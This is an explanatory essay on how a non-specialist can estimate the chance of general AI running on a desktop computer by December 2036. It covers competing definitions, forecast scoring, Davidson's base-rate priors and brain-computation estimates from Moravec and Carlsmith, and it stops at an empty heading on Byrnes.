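# The probability of general AI within ten years, and how a non-specialist can estimate it

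## What the question asks and what a probability answer means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is software that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work about as well as people can, unlike a program built for one job such as chess or translation. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, trace the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud; the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists a few years later. For a long time, AGI was a distant hope. By 2026, many of the largest AI organisations had made it a concrete target for the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, itself one of those organisations.

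Forecasters ask many different questions about AGI, and this one is fairly narrow. General AI here means software at least as good as skilled people at programming and science. The question is how likely it is that such software will run on modest hardware by December 2036. Modest hardware means a computer that one person can buy, such as a desktop with a high-end gaming graphics card. Programming and science are a small part of human work, but they produce new technology, including AI.

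### The technology and where it stands

Today's leading systems are neural networks, large webs of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours describes a cycle in which the network turns a piece of data into a prediction, a program grades the prediction, and small adjustments to the parameters make a better one more likely next time. This cycle repeats over trillions of pieces of data. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, and more of it can let the model work longer on a hard problem. The hardware condition applies only to inference. A model trained in a vast data centre may still run on a desktop, provided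 that its parameters fit in the desktop's memory.

Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while users of a closed model send requests to the owner's machines. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing systems. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer and outsiders cannot, even after searching the web for half an hour. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did little better than guessing on it. A year later, OpenAI's o1 got 70% right, about the same as the specialists.

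By December 2026, AI was strongest at work where a computer or a quick test can check the result. Genewein and colleagues list several examples, including porting Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. 80,000 Hours counted hundreds of important mathematics problems that AI solved in October alone. The length of the programming tasks AI could finish was doubling about every four months. It was weaker at long, ill-defined work whose results are hard to mark right or wrong, including much of science. The most impressive results came from frontier models and often required a lot of computing power.

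### Four conditions, each with a loose and a strict reading

In programming, software passes on a loose reading when it writes code as well as a typical professional. On the scale used by Morris and colleagues, "Competent" performance starts at the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill, and "Expert" performance at the 90th. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, already rates her company's model Claude as equal to its top engineers at coding, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). She is describing her own company's product, though, and writing code on request is only part of an engineer's job. A strict reading covers the whole job. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says an "Automated Coder" exists once the leading AI company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

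Science is harder to define because it covers so many activities. On a loose reading, software must do the thinking of a typical working scientist (reading, calculating, proposing explanations, designing experiments) while people run the laboratory. A stricter reading is among the definitions collected in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND. It requires novel research at or above expert level, from the hypothesis through to carrying out the experiment, which usually takes hands or robots. Another definition in the study requires discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Mathematics fits the loose reading easily, but meeting the strict one in field biology would take a great deal of robotics.

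The readings of "modest hardware" differ most. The loose reading allows any machine that costs less to run than the worker it replaces. Surveys tend to set limits of this sort. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers about machines that work "better and more cheaply than human workers". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a poll of specialists and of forecasters with strong records, sets an even looser limit of five times the cost of equivalent human labour. For a programmer who costs $100 an hour, that allows $500 an hour of computing, while a gaming desktop uses well under a dollar's worth of electricity an hour.

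Requiring general AI to run on a desktop, rather than at the survey's price, would delay the date by about five years if recent trends hold. On those trends, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. A thousandfold gap would close in about five years at that rate, so general AI on a desktop by 2036 would require general AI at the survey's price by about 2031. The delay could be shorter, because prices for reaching a given benchmark score have lately fallen faster than fourfold a year. It could also be longer, because better chips account for only about a 1.5-fold gain each year, with more efficient algorithms supplying the rest, and cheaper computation does not by itself make a large model fit in a small memory.

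The last condition, the ten-year limit, depends on what must have happened by the deadline. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it changes society. These dates can be far apart. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. On the loose reading, general AI counts if it exists in one laboratory in December 2036, even if outsiders learn of it later. On the strict reading, outsiders must be able to run and test it, and to do that on a home computer they would normally need an open-weight model.

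Read literally, the question sets a loose standard for skill (skilled people, though not the best alive), a strict one for hardware (a desktop), and a loose one for time, since it concerns whether the software exists. The probability of meeting all the conditions cannot be higher than the probability of meeting the hardest one, so anyone who thinks the desktop requirement is the main obstacle has reason to spend most of their effort estimating that requirement.

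### Definitions in use

Most published forecasts address a different question from this one, and they use the term AGI to mean different things. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the dispute that followed was about whether the model's abilities counted as general intelligence, and hardly about what those abilities were. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle such disputes with a score from 0% to 100%, on which GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%.

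| Target | Level of skill | Range of work | Limit on cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI by December 2036 | Skilled people | Programming and science | A computer one person can buy |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Better than human workers | Every task | Cheaper than the workers |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour |
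| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Better than humans | Most economically valuable work | None |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Well-educated adult | The main human cognitive abilities | None |

High-level machine intelligence requires the most breadth of these targets. Failure at a single task, such as wiring a new house, is enough to miss it, though the survey exempts work where being human is itself the point, such as serving on a jury. The Forecasting Research Institute's target is easier because it excludes manual work and allows failure on one task in ten. It is still harder than matching skilled programmers and scientists, because software must also outperform about nine in ten people in every occupation that is mainly desk work, including law and accounting. (A footnote to the same results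 instead sets the bar at beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, so it is uncertain which standard the panel had in mind.) OpenAI's definition is stricter than it sounds. Morris and colleagues match it to the "Exceptional" level of their scale, which begins at the 99th percentile in the summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Matching a well-educated adult is the lowest bar in the table, since most well-educated adults can neither program nor do research.

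The order reverses for hardware, where the December 2036 question has the strictest requirement of the six. A forecast for high-level machine intelligence therefore doesn't answer it. Software will probably match people at programming and science well before it can do everything, and it may do so in a data centre long before it can run on a computer that fits under a desk.

Small changes of wording also move the answers, sometimes by decades. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by a date about seventy years earlier than the one they gave for every occupation, although the two are nearly the same event. Similar labels can also refer to different milestones. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work in that survey, but the similarly named milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress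 in 2026* covers only cognitive tasks.

### What the number means

A probability for a one-off event, such as general AI existing by the end of 2036, expresses how confident a forecaster is, given what she knows. It can't be a count of outcomes, because nobody can rerun the decade. Comparing two bets gives the number a definite meaning. Suppose one ticket pays $1,000 at the end of 2036 if general AI exists by then, and another pays the same sum on the same day if a ball drawn blind from an urn of 100 balls is red. She may prefer the urn ticket if 60 balls are red and the AI ticket if only 5 are. If she has no preference when 30 are red, her probability is 30%.

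This establishes what she believes, but not how good her beliefs are. Forecasters judge that by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 30% chance, about 30 in 100 of them happen. A single outcome can't establish calibration, and general AI offers only one. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Community forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus have been well calibrated on resolved questions, but skill at short-range questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

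The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all her questions. Lower is better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. If three of ten questions turn out "yes", someone who answers 30% to all ten is perfectly calibrated and scores (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who gives 80% to the three and 10% to the other seven scores (3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.019. The second forecaster scores better because she distinguished the events that would happen from those that would not, which calibration alone does not require.

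A forecaster also gets her best expected Brier score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes *p* but states *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. Lower scores are better, so raising the number to sound bold, or lowering it to sound sober, makes her expected score worse.

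### Why a median date does not settle the ten-year probability

Many forecasts give a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two people can agree on that date and still give very different probabilities for the next ten years. Both forecasters below have a median at the end of 2045.

| | By the end of 2036 | 2037 to 2045 | After 2045, or never |
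|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Forecaster B | 35% | 15% | 50% |

Forecaster A might think that today's methods lack something important and that researchers will need about a decade to find it. Her figures imply a chance of roughly 1% a year until 2036, then about 6% for each year in which general AI has still not arrived. Forecaster B might think that present methods could well be enough, but that progress will stall if they are not. His yearly chance starts at about 4% and drops to about 3%. 80,000 Hours gives a reason for a view like B's. It argues that spending on computing and the supply of researchers cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either general AI arrives by about then or progress slows.

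Someone who has only the median can assume the same chance every year. A 50% chance over the 19 years from December 2026 then works out to about 3.6% a year, or 31% by December 2036. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it assumes a shape for the curve that A would reject.

Better surveys collect more than one estimate from each respondent. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each person, fitted a smooth curve to each set and averaged the curves. The result was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median forecast was 34 years away. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, and their median was 17 years away. A question about the probability within ten years uses the fixed-year form,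 which produced the later forecasts, but nobody knows which form is more accurate.

Some medians also depend on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving would be some years after 2050, and the probability for each earlier date would be about a fifth lower.

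## Estimating from seventy years without success: Davidson's prior

The field of artificial intelligence dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and human-level machines have been one of its central aims ever since. By December 2026 researchers had worked for seventy years without building general AI. The simplest way to estimate the ten-year probability starts from that record and requires no knowledge of how AI works.

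### Forecasts and their record

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years but was little known outside the specialty. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is important by any standard, and according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026), Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it that month with the company's model Claude.

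Both predictions came true, but even on the generous reading they took nearly four times as long as Simon and Newell had expected. On the strict reading, the theorem took 68 years. Success at chess also did not obviously bring general AI any closer, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

Later forecasters often predicted that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions since 1950 that gave a date for it. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. That year was between 16 and 25 years after the prediction for 21 of the 62 predictions by experts and 13 of the 33 by journalists and other non-experts. The experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they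 had looked much like the others.

One explanation for the cluster is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant, but is distant enough that she won't be embarrassed if it proves wrong. (There was little support for a rival theory, that forecasters choose dates near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of that point.) Another explanation is lack of practice. People forecast well when they repeat a task and quickly learn how they did, and nobody has had that kind of feedback about general AI. Armstrong and Sotala add that steady work is much easier to schedule than new insight. As an example of an insight nobody could date, they gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They guessed from the problem's age that a proof was probably not close, and it came fourteen years later.

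The evidence is a bit weaker than it looks. One person made all the judgement calls, and he counted forecasts of both slightly subhuman and superhuman AI. Only predictions with fairly near dates could have failed by 2012, so it's unsurprising that few of the failures had distant dates. The study is still a good reason to give little weight to a bare date from an expert. But it isn't evidence of when general AI will arrive, because someone who predicts every year that it's twenty years away will eventually be right.

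The physicist Anthony Aguirre was much more cautious. In *The Odds On AI* (2015), his answer to a question about thinking machines on the website Edge, he gave general AI a chance of about 1% within ten years and about 10% within thirty. Human intelligence is the only example of its kind, and evolution took millions of generations to produce it. He suspected that matching it would take nearly as much computation as evolution had used, which would put general AI out of reach for many decades. His 1% was essentially an allowance for error. He multiplied the chance that his analysis was wrong by the higher probability that AI experts tended to give. If both were 10%, the product would be 1%.

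Aguirre's ten years passed without general AI. That is only weak evidence that his forecast was right, because a forecaster who had said 20% would also have expected it not to arrive. Spreading his remaining probability evenly up to 2045 gives a little under 5% for the decade ending in December 2036.

### Treating each year as a trial

Aguirre's number depends on his hunch about how hard intelligence is to build. In his 2021 *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson tried to replace such hunches with the history of other ambitious projects. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one short letter a year, reporting how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that they have not yet succeeded. He asks what probability this person should give to success by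 2036. By success he means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which is broader than programming and science but doesn't require a desktop computer.

Davidson starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, the rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, and the chance for the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 was about 20%.

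Laplace's rule starts too high. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of general AI in 1957 and a 91% chance within ten years, and nobody familiar with research would have believed either. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability, instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. If it is 1/*X*, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*). The chance of failing in that year is therefore (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*), and multiplying such fractions over *m* years gives the chance of failing in all of them. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of success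 within *m* years:

*P* = *m* / (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Here *n* is 70 and *m* is 10. With *X* = 300, the probability is 10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or about 2.6%. With *X* = 100, it is 10/179, or 5.6%. Laplace's rule is the case *X* = 2, which gives 10/81, or 12.3%.

Someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/*X* gives even odds to success within the first *X* − 1 years. Someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 would therefore have thought general AI was as likely as not to take more than three centuries.

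| Chance in the first year, 1957 | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | By December 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | By December 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 20% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,070 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

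Seventy years of failure should change an optimist's estimate much more than a sceptic's. An optimist who began with a yearly chance of success of 1 in 2 must cut it to 1 in 72. A sceptic who began at 1 in 1,000 already expected a long wait, so her estimate should hardly change.

The formula also depends on how firmly one holds the starting belief. Davidson's usual setting treats that belief as if it came from *X* imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. A looser setting that he also finds reasonable makes each real failure count double, so the yearly chance after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + 2*n*). With *X* = 300, this lowers his figure for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%, so the choice of *X* matters much more.

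### Choosing the first-trial probability

To choose *X*, Davidson compares general AI with four reference classes, or groups of past cases. He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that an established research field is trying to build. Such fields have often succeeded within decades. Physicists didn't know of the strong nuclear force in 1930 and had built an atomic bomb by 1945. Engineers went from no sustained powered flight in 1900 to a Moon landing in 1969. The full version from Open Philanthropy lists eleven advances of this kind, with a median completion time of 75 years. Davidson acknowledges that the list is biased because it includes only successes. Even so, he would give general AI at least a 5% chance within the first fifty years of effort, so *X* is at most about 1,000. He would not go above 50%, so *X* is at least about 50.

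Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that they suggest lower odds. Davidson counts two in ten thousand years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He assumes that such a change is more likely in years when technology advances faster, which gives a chance of between 1 in 40 and 1 in 130 that one happens in a year like 1957. General AI is only one of the technologies that might cause the next transformation, so its own chance should be lower, and he sets the ceiling at 1 in 100.

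Davidson relies less on the two remaining classes. The first is other grand technologies that research fields are now pursuing. Giving each of them a generous probability would imply far more breakthroughs per decade than have occurred in the past, which again suggests a ceiling of about 1 in 100. The second is notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. This class has the best data of the four, but he doubts that building general AI is much like proving a theorem.

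He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best estimate. That estimate is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation, and he thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. Lowering *X* from 300 to 100 roughly doubles the ten-year probability, and raising it to 900 cuts the probability to about 1%.

### Researchers and computing power as trials

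Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, but a calculation based on calendar years counts both years equally. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with trials based on effort. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4% a year, so he counts each 4% increase as one trial. Using percentages builds in diminishing returns, since going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 counts the same as going from 100 to 200.

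Davidson's preferred measure of AI research, a count of published papers, grew 11% a year. At that rate a calendar year contains about 2.75 trials. Seventy years then contain about 192.5 trials and the next ten years about 27.5, so with *X* = 300 the formula gives 27.5/(299 + 192.5 + 27.5), or 5.3%. This is only twice the calendar-year result, though the number of trials nearly triples, because faster growth adds to past failures as well as future chances. For 2036 as seen from 2020, Davidson's central figure on this basis was 8%, with a range of 2% to 15%.

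Computing power has grown faster still. To convert this growth into trials, Davidson uses an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that better methods had cut the computation needed for a fixed result 44-fold in seven years. From this he infers that 1% more research is worth about 5% more computation, so he counts a 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system as one trial. As an alternative, he compares the computation used in AI with the amount used in a human lifetime or in all of evolution, an approach similar to Hans Moravec's earlier forecasts based on the brain. Across these versions, his central estimate of the probability of general AI by 2036 is 15%, with a range of 2% to 22%. This is the most speculative of his estimates because it depends on how much computation research is worth and on a forecast of spending up to 2036.

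Davidson's overall estimate is a weighted average. In the central case, he starts with 30% on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on general AI being impossible, then shifts weight away from the versions that had made success by 2020 likely. This gives about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic inputs (*X* = 1,000, slower growth, no weight on computing power and a 20% chance of impossibility) give 1% by 2036. For his optimistic estimate of 18% by 2036, he uses *X* = 100, assumes that spending on the largest system will reach $100 billion, and mostly counts failures only from about 2000, on the view that earlier computers were too weak for a serious attempt.

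### Could the prior be much lower?

In 2018 the researcher Tobias Baumann objected to the common argument that 10% is a modest estimate for general AI within ten years because nobody knows when it will come. He argued that the same ignorance would justify 10% for advanced nanotechnology, 10% for a major nuclear catastrophe and 10% for the collapse of the global financial system. With ten independent events of this kind, the chance that at least one happens within the decade would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With thirty it would be 96%. Such events are rarer than that in real decades, so a person who is truly ignorant should give each one much less than 10%. Baumann put general AI within ten years at no more than 1% to 2%.

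Baumann is right that not knowing when something will happen doesn't make it 10% likely, and Davidson guards against the same error when he uses other grand technologies to set a ceiling on the first-trial probability. But the objection is weaker against an estimate based on some history. A large field has general AI as an explicit goal, most experts think it possible, and the human brain shows that matter can be generally intelligent. None of this is true of turning lead into gold by alchemy, which also failed for centuries, so the same method would give it a far smaller probability. Baumann's low figure also relied on a lack of breakthroughs since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, but developments since 2018 have made that part of his case out of date.

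Davidson's main argument against a very low prior is that it requires beliefs about 1956 that are hard to justify. Under the formula, a 1% chance over the next ten years requires an *X* of about 920, and a 2% chance requires about 420. Seventy years of failure alone can't bring the estimate that low, since even Laplace's extremely optimistic starting point leaves 12%. Someone who says 1% based only on the record of failure must have thought in 1956 that general AI would more likely than not take more than nine hundred years. With *X* = 3,000, she would have been 97% sure that a century of organised effort would fail. Davidson finds that hard to justify, given what other research fields have achieved in less time.

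People have wanted to automate their work since antiquity, so a sceptic might start the count of failures long before 1956. Because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, Davidson weights each year by its growth or technological progress. The whole period before 1956 then amounts to roughly 140 to 220 modern years, and with *X* = 300, his 4.2% falls only to around 3%. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would instead cut the probability for 2036 to about 0.2%. A 20% initial chance that general AI is impossible has a similar effect to Davidson's weighted count, lowering 4.2% to 3.2%.

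A better argument for a very low probability is that research builds in stages, whereas the formula treats every year as an equal and independent chance. Davidson tested versions in which general AI needs several separate achievements, and by 2020 their results were within a factor of two of the simple formula's, mostly somewhat higher. The results were that close because these versions left open how many achievements were still missing. Suppose instead that three independent achievements are known to be missing, and that each has a 20% chance by 2036. The chance of all three is then 0.2³, or 0.8%. But this argument requires knowing what today's AI lacks, which the hermit of 1956 doesn't know.

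### What the method leaves out

Davidson's prior excludes evidence about what AI programs can do, how fast they are improving, how much computation general AI might need and what AI researchers expect. The probability would be the same if the best program in 2026 could barely play chess, provided that spending and staff had grown as much as they actually have.

Davidson deliberately left out judgements about how far the field has come. Such judgements are easy to get wrong, as Simon and Newell showed, and an estimate that doesn't depend on them can be used to check both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. But he never offered his central estimate, an 8% chance of general AI by 2036, as his full opinion. In 2021 he thought the evidence he had left out made the figure too high for the near future, because the best systems were plainly far from general AI. Assuming no success by the end of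 2025 lowered the estimate to 4.6%. That assumption has since turned out to be true, so the 8% figure is out of date.

By December 2026, the evidence left out of the formula no longer clearly supports a lower estimate. Leaving out evidence once made the estimate too high, but it may now make it too low, because the formula doesn't include AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment, which depends on how much more likely such progress is if general AI is near than if it is distant.

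Davidson also concedes that his judgements are too rough to change much if the target became slightly easier or harder. The narrower range of work in the present question should bring the date forward and the desktop requirement should push it back, but we can't estimate the size of either effect from the reference classes. For someone with no other information, 3% to 6% by December 2036 is a reasonable starting estimate. This range covers the calendar-year results for *X* between about 100 and 300, the researcher-based result of 5.3%, and Davidson's own average, updated for the lack of success through 2025.

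## Estimating from the brain: how much computing power human ability needs

Unlike the record of failure, the human brain gives some information about how hard general AI is to build, because it already does programming and science. It weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb. A machine can have the same abilities unless the brain depends on some physical process that computers cannot imitate, as a few scientists and philosophers believe it does.

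Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to predict when general AI will arrive from the computing power of the brain. They estimate how many operations the brain carries out each second, then use the falling price of computing to project when a machine of that speed will become affordable. They must also assume that somebody will have written the software by then.

### Moravec's retina calculation

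In the early 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer judge distances from pairs of camera images. The computer performed about a million operations a second, far too few to do this in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed, and set out to calculate how much faster computers needed to be.

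Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand what it does unusually well. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling by volume gives 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions a second for the whole brain.

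Moravec's earlier estimates were lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he first compared switching operations in brains and circuits, which gave 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons (nerve cells), which gave 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The estimate rose a hundredfold in about 25 years, mostly because he changed how he calculated it.

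Moravec's predicted dates also changed. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the machine in about ten years. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected 10¹³ operations a second from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. By 1998 his target was ten times higher, but computing prices were falling faster, and he expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

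He was about right on speed. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, according to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023). (Instructions and floating-point operations are different units, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.) However, supercomputers had passed 10¹³ by the early 2000s, and general AI did not follow. Moravec expected a delay because, he argued, nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars just to imitate one person, so AI research would have to wait until computing power was cheap. Even if he was right, his date is only for a precondition of general AI, and general AI itself could come much later.

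Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chips had about 1/30 of that power, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. Later programs undermined this check. By Byrnes's estimate, a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. The computation a task needs depends heavily on the algorithm, so Kasparov's brain was evidence about only one way of playing chess.

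### Counting synapses

The most careful estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy. His main method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is to count the signals between neurons. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which cross synapses to reach other neurons. The synapse's strength sets how far a spike pushes the next neuron towards or away from firing. In the simplest computer model, each arriving spike takes one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the neuron's running total. The brain's computation per second is then the number of synapses, times the spikes reaching each one per second, times the operations per spike.

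Most estimates put the number of synapses between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The firing rate is harder to measure, partly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Several earlier forecasters assumed 100 spikes a second, which Carlsmith thinks is far too high because spikes use energy. According to a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averaged even 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. At one FLOP per spike at each synapse, the low end is 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high end is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

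Treating each spike as one addition may be too simple, because the effect of a spike changes over several thousandths of a second, the branches of a neuron may do calculations of their own, and synapses change as the brain learns. Allowing up to 100 operations per spike raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One estimate for simulating the behaviour of individual molecules is 10⁴³ FLOP/s, but most of that detail probably doesn't affect what the brain can do, just as a weather forecast doesn't need to track every molecule of air.

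Carlsmith compares this range with results from other methods. Like Moravec, he scales up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already imitate. He gives this method less weight because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. Some recent models of retinal cells also suggest higher estimates than Moravec's.

Energy sets a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and on 20 watts the brain can't erase more than roughly 10²² bits a second. Nearly all of the brain's energy may go on other things, such as moving signals along nerve fibres, so the true figure could be far lower. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. (The 10²⁰ to 10²¹ behind one well-known forecast, of under 1% by 2043, is close to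 this ceiling.)

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, though less might also do. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a new one, though a different design might need half as many. He also warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s spans a factor of ten thousand, and he does not claim that the answer must fall within it.

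### A brain beside a gaming card

A fast processor is no use if the numbers it needs do not fit in memory or arrive too slowly. Carlsmith sets this problem aside, but it may well be the main one for a desktop computer. A rough estimate can assume 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike a second, with one operation per spike and one byte to store each synapse's strength. Moravec also assumed one byte, which is somewhat generous, since a 2015 study found that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, a little over half a byte.

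| | Brain, by this count | One RTX 4090 | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | About 1 |
| Reading from memory | 10¹⁴ bytes a second | 10¹² bytes a second | 100 |
| Storage | 100 terabytes | 24 gigabytes | About 4,200 |

Storage is by far the tightest limit. Even at one bit per synapse, the synapses' strengths would fill about 520 cards. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran into this problem when he simulated a brain-sized network. He didn't have the 10,000 terabytes that his model's synapses required, so the program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step.

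Moravec expected cheap machines to have enough memory as well as enough speed. He had observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and his brain estimates had the same ratio. Graphics cards broke this pattern, and the RTX 4090 can perform about 3,500 operations per second for each byte of its memory.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that chips improve about 1.5-fold a year, which gives a rough date for closing each gap. Starting from the 2022 card, a desktop would reach Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in about 2028 and the top of his range, 10¹⁷, in about 2040. If we assume memory grows at the same rate, a single card would hold 100 terabytes in about 2043. So by 2036 a desktop will probably be fast enough to match a brain, but it will have far too little memory to store one synapse by synapse.

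### Byrnes's case for a desktop

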